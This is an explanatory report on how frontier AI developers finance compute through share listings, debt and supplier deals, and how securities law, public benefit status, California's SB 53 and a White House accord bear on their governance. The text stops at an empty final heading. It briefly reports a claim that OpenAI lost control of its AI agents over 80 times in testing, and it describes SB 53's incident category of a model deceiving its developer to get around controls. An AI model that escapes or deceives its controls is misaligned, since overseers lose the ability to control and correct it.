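# How frontier AI developers raise money through stock listings and debt, and what it does to their governance

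## How frontier AI developers pay for computing power

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers whose shares trade in Hong Kong. All of them depend on computing power, or compute, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Developers use these chips to train new models and run existing ones for customers. Compute is the largest operating expense at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

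Developers have promised to buy far more compute than their current revenue can pay for. They cover the difference by selling shares, borrowing, and getting other companies to borrow for them. Those who supply the money sometimes gain power over the company or a strong interest in development continuing. This matters for safety because a developer that wants to hold back a dangerous model needs directors who are free to make that decision and enough money to survive it.

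### Why developers order capacity years ahead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. A developer therefore has to guess how much computing power its customers will want in two years' time and sign a contract for it now. This contract is called a compute commitment, a promise to buy or lease capacity in future years. Many are take-or-pay, which means the buyer pays for the agreed capacity even if it does not use it.

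Amodei gave Patel an example of how badly the guess can go wrong. Anthropic started 2026 with revenue running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold each year. If that growth continued, revenue would be running at $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Buying $1 trillion a year of compute from that point, to match the forecast, would bankrupt the company if revenue reached only $800 billion, grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or grew as forecast but a year late. If the company bought too little, it would have to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers.

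In the same interview, Amodei illustrated the economics with round numbers. In his example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and half goes to research, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers want less than expected, the compute bill stays the same and the spare chips go to research. The company then trains stronger models but makes less profit, or none. This implies, though Amodei did not say so, that weak sales slow the development of more capable systems only once the money runs short.

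Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and that it owes much of this even if its AI is little used. But many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to large customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, but in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

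### How much the industry has promised

Five companies planned up to $828 billion of capital expenditures (spending on buildings, chips and other equipment) in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Several of these four were until recently among the world's most reliable producers of spare cash, and some are now looking to borrow or raise more money.

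Commitments for later years are larger still. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion, with some leases running for 30 years. The count is rough because companies define these commitments differently. It includes some spending on things like consumer hardware and content licences, but leaves out existing debt and leases already running.

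In August, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley also counted about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, which do not yet appear among a company's official debts, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Their count covered a slightly different group of companies, which included the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. The group had a further $770 billion of debt and leases on its balance sheets. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put leases that had not yet begun at $1.09 trillion in early August, for the same five companies that Bloomberg later counted.

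Adding all these numbers together would count some of the same money more than once. In November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of that money will go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which will use it to pay for the buildings and chips counted in their own totals. Capital spending in 2026 also includes payments on commitments from earlier years.

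Axios points out that companies could in theory renegotiate their commitments. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that long contracts for memory, power and buildings have made it wishful thinking to suppose that Big Tech can simply stop spending. I lean towards the column's view because, as Axios itself reports, suppliers and builders borrow against the commitments, so they cannot easily release the companies from them.

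### Where the money comes from

When an American company fails, bankruptcy law sets the order in which people get their money back. Secured lenders are paid first, up to the value of the assets pledged to them. Unsecured creditors are next, including bondholders, suppliers with unpaid bills, and a cloud provider whose compute contract the failed company has broken. Preferred shareholders follow, and ordinary shareholders get whatever remains, which is often nothing. While the company is healthy, shareholders generally have more power than lenders, because they elect the directors and lenders have only the rights their contracts give them.

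**Private share sales.** A young developer usually begins by selling preferred shares to venture funds and other large investors. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion this way, at a valuation of $965 billion. Preferred shareholders typically have a right to get their original money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. They also negotiate for access to the accounts, a veto over certain decisions (such as a sale of the company) and sometimes a board seat. If the company misses its plan, it doesn't have to repay them, but it will have to sell its next shares at a lower price. This leaves founders and staff with a smaller part of the company, and earlier investors often have terms that protect them at the founders' expense.

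**Convertible notes** are loans that can turn into shares. Until they convert, the holder has a claim on the company's assets ahead of every shareholder, but usually has no vote. The holder converts to share in the gains if the company does well, but can keep the note as debt if it does poorly. The company may then have to repay the loan when cash is hardest to raise.

A company can also record a loss on its convertible notes because its share price has risen. If a $100 note converts into ten shares at $10 each and the share price rises to $30, the holder has a claim on $300 of shares. A company that values its notes at current prices then records a $200 loss, though it has paid out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes an $80 billion loss in Anthropic's accounts to this effect. The company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

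In a public listing, a company sells shares to anyone who wants them, and the shares then trade on an exchange. Anthropic (2026) reported that its November 2026 offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Buyers of ordinary shares are paid last if the company fails. They get any votes their class of share carries and can sell on any trading day. Missing its plan does not put the company in default to them, but it does lower the share price, often within minutes. The lower price makes the next sale of shares more expensive for the company and reduces the wealth of every employee who holds stock.

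**Supplier financing.** A chip or cloud company can help pay for its own sales by investing in a customer or lending to it. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip maker Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A supplier that has lent against the chips may be first in the repayment order, while one that has bought shares is last.

Suppliers that fund a developer can get unusual rights, because they also control computing power the developer cannot do without. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Revenue targets tie safety decisions directly to funding, even if nobody intended it. A developer that holds back a product for safety reasons and misses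 the target could lose funding when it has already given up income. The Broadcom notes carry 9% compound interest, so the developer pays no cash at first and owes more later. If the full $42 billion were drawn on the first day and interest compounded yearly, the debt would be about $65 billion after five years.

Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the Broadcom loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Forlini notes that Anthropic's cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors, and could put their own need for compute first. A supplier may itself need to borrow. In August Broadcom was in talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise over $60 billion of debt for chips that would go to Anthropic and others (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn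 of debt for Anthropic's chips*). Lenders who have never dealt with the developer then bear some of the risk that it misses its plan.

**Corporate bonds.** A large company with steady income, such as Alphabet or Meta, can borrow by selling investors bonds backed by its general promise to repay. Bondholders are repaid before shareholders if the company fails, but they normally have no vote. They are protected by covenants, which are terms in the loan contract that restrict the borrower or let the lender act if a condition is not met. Financially strong borrowers agree to few covenants, while weaker ones may have to accept limits on further borrowing. If the company falls short of its plans but keeps paying interest, bondholders lose only through a fall in the market price of their bonds. If it misses a payment, they can usually demand full repayment immediately.

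Bondholders are cautious about a developer's solvency. They receive the same interest whether a new model is a great success or merely adequate, so they have little reason to want a gamble. Harm to outsiders matters to them only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer, and a long voluntary pause could worry them just as much.

**Loans to a special-purpose vehicle.** A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company that exists to own an asset, such as a data centre, and to borrow against it. The developer or a cloud company signs a long lease, which the SPV uses to get loans for construction. The lenders have first claim on the rent and the building. Covenants commonly let them hold cash back from the SPV's owners if the rent no longer covers the debt payments by a comfortable margin. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders can take the data centre and look for another tenant,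 but they cannot claim the tenant's other property unless the tenant, or a richer company behind it, has given a guarantee. The Advisor Perspectives column describes large firms that promise to pay if weaker customers cannot. Arrangements of this kind finance much of the data-centre construction for OpenAI.

Leasing appeals to tenants because someone else raises the money. Morgan Stanley's analysts observed that builders can borrow and finish the capacity before the big cloud companies have paid anything or recorded a liability. But this makes it harder to work out how much debt depends on a single developer's forecast.

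### How a company lists its shares in the United States

Listing takes months and happens in stages. Anthropic's own dates in 2026 show the sequence.

1. **Confidential draft.** The company sends a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share offerings, whose staff review it and ask for changes. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had done this, in a notice that gave no price and no number of shares.
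2. **Public filing.** The registration statement, usually on Form S-1, becomes public at least 15 days before the road show, in which executives present the company to large investors. It contains the prospectus, the document that offers the shares, with a section of risk factors that lists what could make the investment lose value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October with blanks where the price would go. Amendments then fill in and update the figures.
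3. **Pricing.** The SEC declares the statement effective, and the company and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, settle the price. Both things happened on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share.
4. **Trading.** The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, and the sale closed the next day.

During much of this process the company is in a quiet period, when securities law limits what it may say in public. Liability for false or incomplete statements is separate. The SEC reviews whether the company has disclosed enough, not whether the shares are a good investment or the product is safe. The cover of every prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has not approved the securities.

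A stock listing reveals facts that a private company can keep to itself. In early September, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found compute commitments of a little over $180 billion in Anthropic's announcements, but no audited accounts. By mid-November the public figure was $900.9 billion. Some of the increase came from contracts that Anthropic signed in the meantime, but much of it came from earlier commitments that had not been public.

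### Votes without ownership

Under a multi-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others, and some may carry none. For example, if a founder owns 10% of a company's shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote each, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by others. The founder therefore wins every ordinary ballot with 10% of the financial stake. Anthropic has gone further, with a single founders' share that has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

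A listed company is a "controlled company" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The main American exchanges let controlled companies operate without a majority of independent directors and without fully independent committees for executive pay and director nominations, but they still require an independent audit committee.

This kind of control can help or hurt safety. It lets a cautious founder accept a fall in the share price without being voted out by investors, but it also lets a reckless founder ignore investors who are worried. Outside shareholders can do little beyond selling their shares, complaining or suing.

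### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*. Directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

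The duty to "balance" interests does not set how much weight each one gets. A director meets it by making an informed decision with no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve that decision. This standard would protect a board that delayed a profitable model over a safety concern, as well as a board that heard the same concern and released the model. If directors had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not by itself count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, which makes it hard to win damages from them personally.

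Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, so someone harmed by an AI system cannot sue on that ground but can still bring other kinds of lawsuit.

Listing greatly reduces the stake a shareholder needs to bring such a suit at a very large company. At Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion, the required 2% stake was worth roughly $19 billion. Once its shares were trading, about 24,100 shares would be enough, worth about $2 million at the offer price of $83. A pension fund or a well-funded campaign group could easily meet that threshold, though it is unclear what they could prove, given how much discretion the statute gives directors. A shareholder who thinks the board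 has been too careful with profits can bring the same kind of suit.

Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) probably matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. Directors of ordinary Delaware corporations already have wide freedom in day-to-day decisions, but once they put the company up for sale for cash, they must generally seek the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC could have considered the effect on the forum as well as the price.

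There is little precedent for listing a public benefit corporation (PBC) like Anthropic or OpenAI. The listed PBCs that ABC News names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and sell nothing comparable. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that investors may also pay less for shares in a company whose directors can legally put something else ahead of profit.

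### Three questions about any developer

For safety, the terms of all this financing come down to three questions.

The board formally has the power to block a risky release, so it matters who elects the directors and who can remove them. Lenders and suppliers also have a kind of veto because they can refuse further money, but they have more reason to use it when a company earns too little than when it releases a model too soon.

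Anthropic's obligations for the 12 months from the end of September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, or nearly $18 billion a quarter on average. A three-month delay to a new model would not waste all of that quarter's spending, because older models would still bring in revenue and researchers could use the spare chips. The danger is that customers who are free to leave would go to a competitor while the bills for later years stayed the same. Who absorbs that loss depends on the financing. Shareholders can absorb a great deal of it without the company failing, but debt payments with fixed dates are harder to postpone.

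An executive who calls the company's product dangerous may push down the share price, alarm lenders and give lawyers a statement to use against the company. An employee who says the same may lose their job and their shares. But investors who lose money can also sue over what the company left out.

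## What securities law requires companies to say about risk

American securities law deals with dangerous businesses mainly by requiring them to disclose their risks. A developer could tell investors that its models might help someone build a biological weapon and still sell its shares, as long as it gave buyers the important facts. Courts and regulators punish companies that withhold or misstate such facts when they know them.

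Disclosure rules apply to "material" facts. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. A 10% chance of an event that would wipe out a company worth $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which any investor would want to know about. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the risk is material. This calculation measures investors' losses, so deaths among the public affect it mostly through the lawsuits, bans and lost customers that would follow.

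### Risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on the content of filings, requires companies to disclose their risks. According to the text reprinted in the National Law Review, a company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky" and give each risk a heading that adequately describes it. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, such as a recession, and requires any they do list to go at the end of the section. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of no more than two pages.

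Item 105 sets no fine of its own, but SEC staff enforce it before a listing by commenting on the company's draft, and they can hold up the sale until the company responds. They can compare the draft with the company's website and its executives' interviews. After the listing, investors can enforce the rule by suing.

### Liability for the registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that was required or was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Buyers must show that their shares were registered under that statement, which is harder once other shares are trading, but they don't have to show that anyone lied or, in most cases, that they read the document.

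The company is liable for misstatements in its prospectus, even honest mistakes. Its directors, the executives who sign and the underwriters are liable too, unless they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. This gives underwriters' lawyers a reason to question management closely about every claim. Their questioning probably leads companies to disclose more risks than the SEC's comments do.

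Damages depend on how far the share price has fallen. If a buyer paid $80 in the offering and the share was worth $50 when the suit began, the buyer can claim $30. For 100 million shares, the claims would total $3 billion. Defendants pay less if they can prove that something other than the misleading disclosure caused part of the fall.

Much of what a developer writes about catastrophe is opinion. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion can create liability under Section 11 if the speaker did not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if the company left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would have expected to hear. For example, a company could be liable for writing "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without disclosing that its own safety team had concluded the opposite. The court added that companies need not report every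 internal disagreement.

### Fraud, and the protection for forecasts

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers statements made anywhere, including in a podcast or an essay, that could influence people who trade a company's securities. Investors must prove that the statement was false or misleading about something material, that the speaker knew this or was reckless, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. For shares that trade in an active market, courts usually presume reliance, because the price reflects public information. SpaceX's arbitration clause may keep its shareholders from bringing such claims in court.

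The SEC can also sue under Rule 10b-5, without proving reliance or loss. It can seek fines, repayment of profits and a ban on serving as an officer or director. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. Investors who sue under it must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Outside the prospectus, executives are therefore usually free to say nothing about catastrophic risks, and silence is safer than discussing them and leaving something out. In the prospectus, however, omitting a risk that Item 105 requires the company to disclose is enough for liability under Section 11.

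In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects a forward-looking statement from private lawsuits if the company identifies it as a forecast and adds meaningful cautions, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour does not protect statements about present facts or stop the SEC from suing. It also does not cover initial public offerings, where a company can only ask a court to apply an older doctrine that excuses forecasts surrounded by specific warnings. A developer's forecasts therefore have less protection when it first sells shares to the public than after it is listed.

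SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested another safe harbour in February 2026 (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*). It would protect listed companies from shareholder suits for not reporting how highly publicised events affected them. Depending on the wording, a developer might use it to say less about a widely reported AI incident.

### The quiet period

Until a company publicly files its registration statement, Section 5 of the 1933 Act generally bars it from offering shares to the public. Sending the SEC a confidential draft does not lift the bar. After the public filing, the company can make written offers only through the prospectus or other documents that meet SEC conditions. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so that publicity which builds interest in the company can count even if nobody mentions shares. Lawyers call a breach gun-jumping. The rules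 have several exceptions:

- A company can speak more than 30 days before filing if it does not mention the offering and takes reasonable steps to stop the material from spreading later.
- It can keep releasing the kind of factual business information it regularly gives customers. This probably covers a safety report on a new model, but it does not cover forecasts.
- It can publish a short notice with basic facts about the offering, as Anthropic did in June 2026.
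- It can talk to large professional investors to find out if they are interested.
- Since 2005, it can give press interviews after filing if it does not pay for the coverage and files the article with the SEC within four business days.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave *Playboy* an interview on 22 April 2004, a week before Google filed to go public, according to CRN's *Google Playboy Article May Raise Concerns*. The magazine published it in August, just as Google was about to take bids for its shares. *Google to Playboy* (2004) describes how Google responded by printing the interview as an appendix to its prospectus, with three corrections in a new risk factor. This made the founders' casual remarks part of a document covered by Section 11.

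In a warning quoted by CBS News, Google told investors that if a court found a violation, the company might for a year have to buy back the shares at the original price. Google's *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1* (2004) put the offering at 19.6 million shares, or about $1.7 billion at the final price of $85. The shares then rose, so buyers had no reason to ask for their money back.

The right to a refund is worth most when the share price falls. Anthropic's offering raised $93.5 billion, so if a court had given every buyer a refund right and the shares had fallen by 30%, the company could have lost about $28 billion. Delay is a more likely penalty. CRN reports that the SEC made the software company Salesforce postpone its 2004 listing after its chief executive cooperated with a *New York Times* article. The listing went ahead six weeks after the article appeared.

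It isn't clear that a warning about AI counts as an offer. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone is not obviously encouraging people to buy shares, but the statement also suggests that the company's technology is extraordinarily powerful, which can be good publicity. A cautious lawyer would want to avoid testing how the SEC sees such warnings.

SEC Chairman Atkins said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules, which the SEC has not updated in more than 20 years, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). A separate SEC proposal would let more companies use offering communications now limited to large, established issuers, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Transformative Rule Changes To The Registered Offering Process*. Looser rules would give executives less reason to avoid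 talking about risk around the time of a listing.

### A 10% chance of catastrophe

A hypothetical AI developer has filed to go public. Three weeks before trading starts, its chief executive says on a podcast that there is a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe within ten years. The company's prospectus contains the sentence "we consider the risk of catastrophic harm from our models to be remote."

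The company's lawyers would first argue that the executive was talking about AI from every developer, while the prospectus is only about the company's own models. That's a reasonable distinction, but the company needs to explain it in the prospectus. Otherwise many readers would think that the company had given investors a more comforting answer than its executive gave on the podcast.

Item 105 requires the company to discuss a 10% chance of catastrophe because a risk that large is almost certainly material. SEC staff who had heard the podcast could ask the company to explain or remove the word "remote", and could delay the offering until it did.

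Under Section 11, a court could treat the sentence as an opinion that the company's chief executive did not hold. The company would be liable without proof of intent. To avoid liability, directors would have to show that they had looked into the matter, which would be hard if none of them had asked about a widely heard podcast. The company could defeat a buyer's claim by proving that the buyer already knew the sentence was untrue.

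Under Rule 10b-5, the podcast statement is not fraud if the chief executive believes it. The sentence in the prospectus might be fraud, and the podcast would be evidence of what the chief executive thought when signing. But investors would struggle to show that the company deceived the market about a view its chief executive had stated publicly.

The safe harbour for forecasts would not protect the prospectus, because this is an initial offering. A year later, the executive could give the same estimate with more protection by calling it a forecast and pointing listeners to written warnings.

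**The quiet period.** A recorded podcast counts as a written communication. If the podcast was also an offer, the company could file a transcript within four business days. The 10% estimate would then be on file with the SEC alongside a prospectus in which the company called the risk remote.

Investors would probably sue only after a fall in the share price, and a global catastrophe might leave nobody able to sue. A lawsuit is more realistic after a smaller accident. If one of the company's models carried out a costly cyberattack and the shares fell by 20%, lawyers would search everything the company had said about risk and find both statements. The company could still argue that a cyberattack was not the danger it had called remote.

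The company could avoid the conflict by printing the 10% estimate in the prospectus with the reasons for it. Most lawyers would probably prefer to write that advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm and that the company cannot estimate how likely this is. They would also ask the chief executive to stop giving numbers. Investors would get a more honest description than "remote", but the public would no longer hear the chief executive's estimate.

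Both effects are plausible. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Unscripted warnings also carry legal risks beyond investor suits. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against five developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Claims Journal reported that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Still, executives can decide that speaking is worth the risk, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has kept publishing essays on the subject.

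### Whether risk factors inform anyone

A common objection is that risk factors are too generic to be informative. Eth and Greer (2024), in *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors*, note that companies include them in nearly every public filing and press release. Disclosing a danger usually lowers a company's risk of being sued, so it has a reason to list every danger it can think of. A reader who sees existential risk and exchange rates on the same list cannot tell which one worries management.

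Research on ordinary companies gives the other side some support. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that riskier American companies wrote more about risk, and that investors' assessments of risk moved with these disclosures. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that companies that changed the wording of their regular reports tended to have worse share returns later, especially if they changed the risk factors. Prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, so most investors seem to have missed the information at first. This suggests that a developer's second and third annual reports may be more useful than its prospectus, because readers can see what has changed. Neither study covered catastrophic risk, where there is much less experience to check the wording against.

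Risk factors are more informative about things that have already happened than about things that might. In *Key Considerations for Updating 2024 Annual Report Risk Factors*, the law firm White & Case advises companies not to describe a cyber risk as hypothetical once they have experienced it. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over filings that presented the misuse of user data as a possibility when the company knew it had happened.

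The same problem could arise for AI developers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, OpenAI could not safely tell investors only that its agents "could" escape control. Some lawyers now suggest adding a paragraph saying that risk factors are opinions about the future and that any past events they mention are only examples. If courts accept this, the risk factors section will become less useful.

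The objection is therefore mostly right about broad warnings that AI may be dangerous. It is weaker for specific facts, such as the number of incidents or a test that a model failed, because leaving these out can make the broad warning misleading.

### Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The SEC (2022) found that Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew after the first crash that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue, but assured the public that the aircraft was safe. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

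The SEC's order against Boeing, which NYU Law quotes, concerned a failure to use reasonable care in public statements in November 2018 and April 2019. The SEC did not have to prove that Boeing meant to deceive anyone. An AI developer would face a similar risk if it told the public that an incident was under control while its engineers knew of an unfixed fault.

Boeing's penalty was little more than one day of its 2022 revenue, so the fine itself is a weak deterrent. The SEC penalized Boeing for reassuring people about the aircraft, and its case did not depend on whether the company should have built or grounded it. A company that had said less would have faced less liability.

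### Directors' duty to watch for danger

Delaware's courts deal more directly with how boards oversee risk. Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors fail in either duty, but they rarely win because they have to prove bad faith.

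*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, did not discuss it regularly, and had no process for managers to report serious problems. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to continue, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream and that ordinary compliance by managers did not amount to oversight by the board.

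A lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety, even after the first crash. The judge let their main claim go ahead, and insurers then paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle it. In both cases the courts decided only whether the allegations were strong enough to proceed, and neither case went to trial.

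Model safety could easily be mission critical for Anthropic or OpenAI, which are both Delaware companies, so their directors should want regular reports on it and minutes showing that they discussed them. But because the standard is about oversight, it would probably protect a board that heard every warning and released the model anyway, unless the board acted in bad faith or knowingly broke the law. The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation would probably offer similar protection.

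### California's rule on statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53 covers developers' statements to anyone, including people who own no shares. It came into force on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that the ban covers statements about a developer's compliance with its published safety framework. Catastrophic risk means roughly a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

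SB 53 doesn't require proof that an investor lost money, so the imaginary company that called its risk "remote" could violate it even if its shares went up. But the legislature exempted statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic earned that much about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

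The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). These reports could make it harder for a company to tell investors later that it had not known about a problem.

SB 53 seems to have remained law through its first year. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed it among three enacted state laws on frontier AI, along with New York's and Illinois's. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported in June on a draft bill in the House of Representatives that would put a three-year block on state laws that target AI model development. The bill would also require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks.

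California has given little sign yet of how strictly it will enforce the rule on statements. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. When the California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards, the suit's caption cited the state's older unfair competition and nuisance laws. Unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can sometimes count each misled person as a separate violation. For a product with millions of users, the penalties could be far higher than under SB 53.

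### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In December the companies each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

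Securities law could make these promises harder to break quietly. A company that tells investors it has met the accord's commitments is liable if the claim is materially false. A critical audit would also give directors a written warning, which shareholders could use to argue that the board had ignored a known danger. That risk gives a company reason to choose a lenient auditor or limit what it examines. Accountants who certify the financial statements in a prospectus can be liable to investors under Section 11, but a safety auditor would normally face that liability only if it agreed to let the company use its report in the prospectus as an expert opinion.

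## The SpaceX listing that took xAI public

xAI, which makes the Grok models, reached the stock market as part of a rocket company. Elon Musk controlled it, and he also controlled both of the companies it merged with on the way.

In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, by issuing new shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting about $12 billion of X's debt, most of it left over from his 2022 purchase of Twitter. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026, again with shares. Press reports valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which would have given xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each deal, and no outside bidder tested the prices.

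xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. At that time Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its charitable mission. The change probably made little practical difference, because it was mainly directors and shareholders who could enforce the duty, and Musk controlled the company. But it did take away a legal argument that a cautious director could have used for accepting lower profits.

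### The offering and the share price

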